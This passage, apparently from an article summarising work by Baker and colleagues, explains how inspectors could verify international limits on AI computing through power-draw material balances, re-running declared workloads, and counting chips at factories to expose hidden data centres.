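Inspectors can use the sensors to apply a material balance to computing. They estimate how much computing a data centre's chips did from its power draw, then add up how much the owner's declared work should have taken. They also re-run samples of that work on computers they trust, to check that the owner described it honestly. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the estimate, the owner has to explain the rest. This check has the same weakness as one based on a fab's yield, because chips never run at full speed and how close they normally get varies with the task.

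According to Baker and colleagues, each layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But most of the technical parts either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain possible to circumvent until there is substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

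Counting chips at the factory is less ambitious technically, and much of it has precedents. It can't establish whether anyone trained a forbidden model, but it could help detect hidden data centres, where monitoring devices attached to known chips are least useful. Suppose factories make 10 million chips and inspectors have monitoring devices on 9.8 million. Comparing the two numbers shows that 200,000 chips are running unobserved or sitting in storage.

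This works only if the factory count is accurate enough. A gap of 200,000 chips would mean very little if the count were uncertain by 5%, or 500,000 chips, but it would be worth investigating if the uncertainty were 1%, or 100,000. Baker and colleagues want to cover any use of thousands of chips over several months, and even a count as accurate as a uranium balance could not detect violations that small. Inspectors would have to rely on a complete register of individual chips, or on people who disclosed the violations.

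Having inspectors sample chips at the fab would also help the on-chip layer, where Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem.

A factory count can't include chips that companies already own. Some versions of the taps and sensors could help fill this gap because they can be added to existing hardware. If the five largest owners agreed to install them, the devices would cover about 71% of the world's AI computing power, based on ownership figures for the end of 2025.
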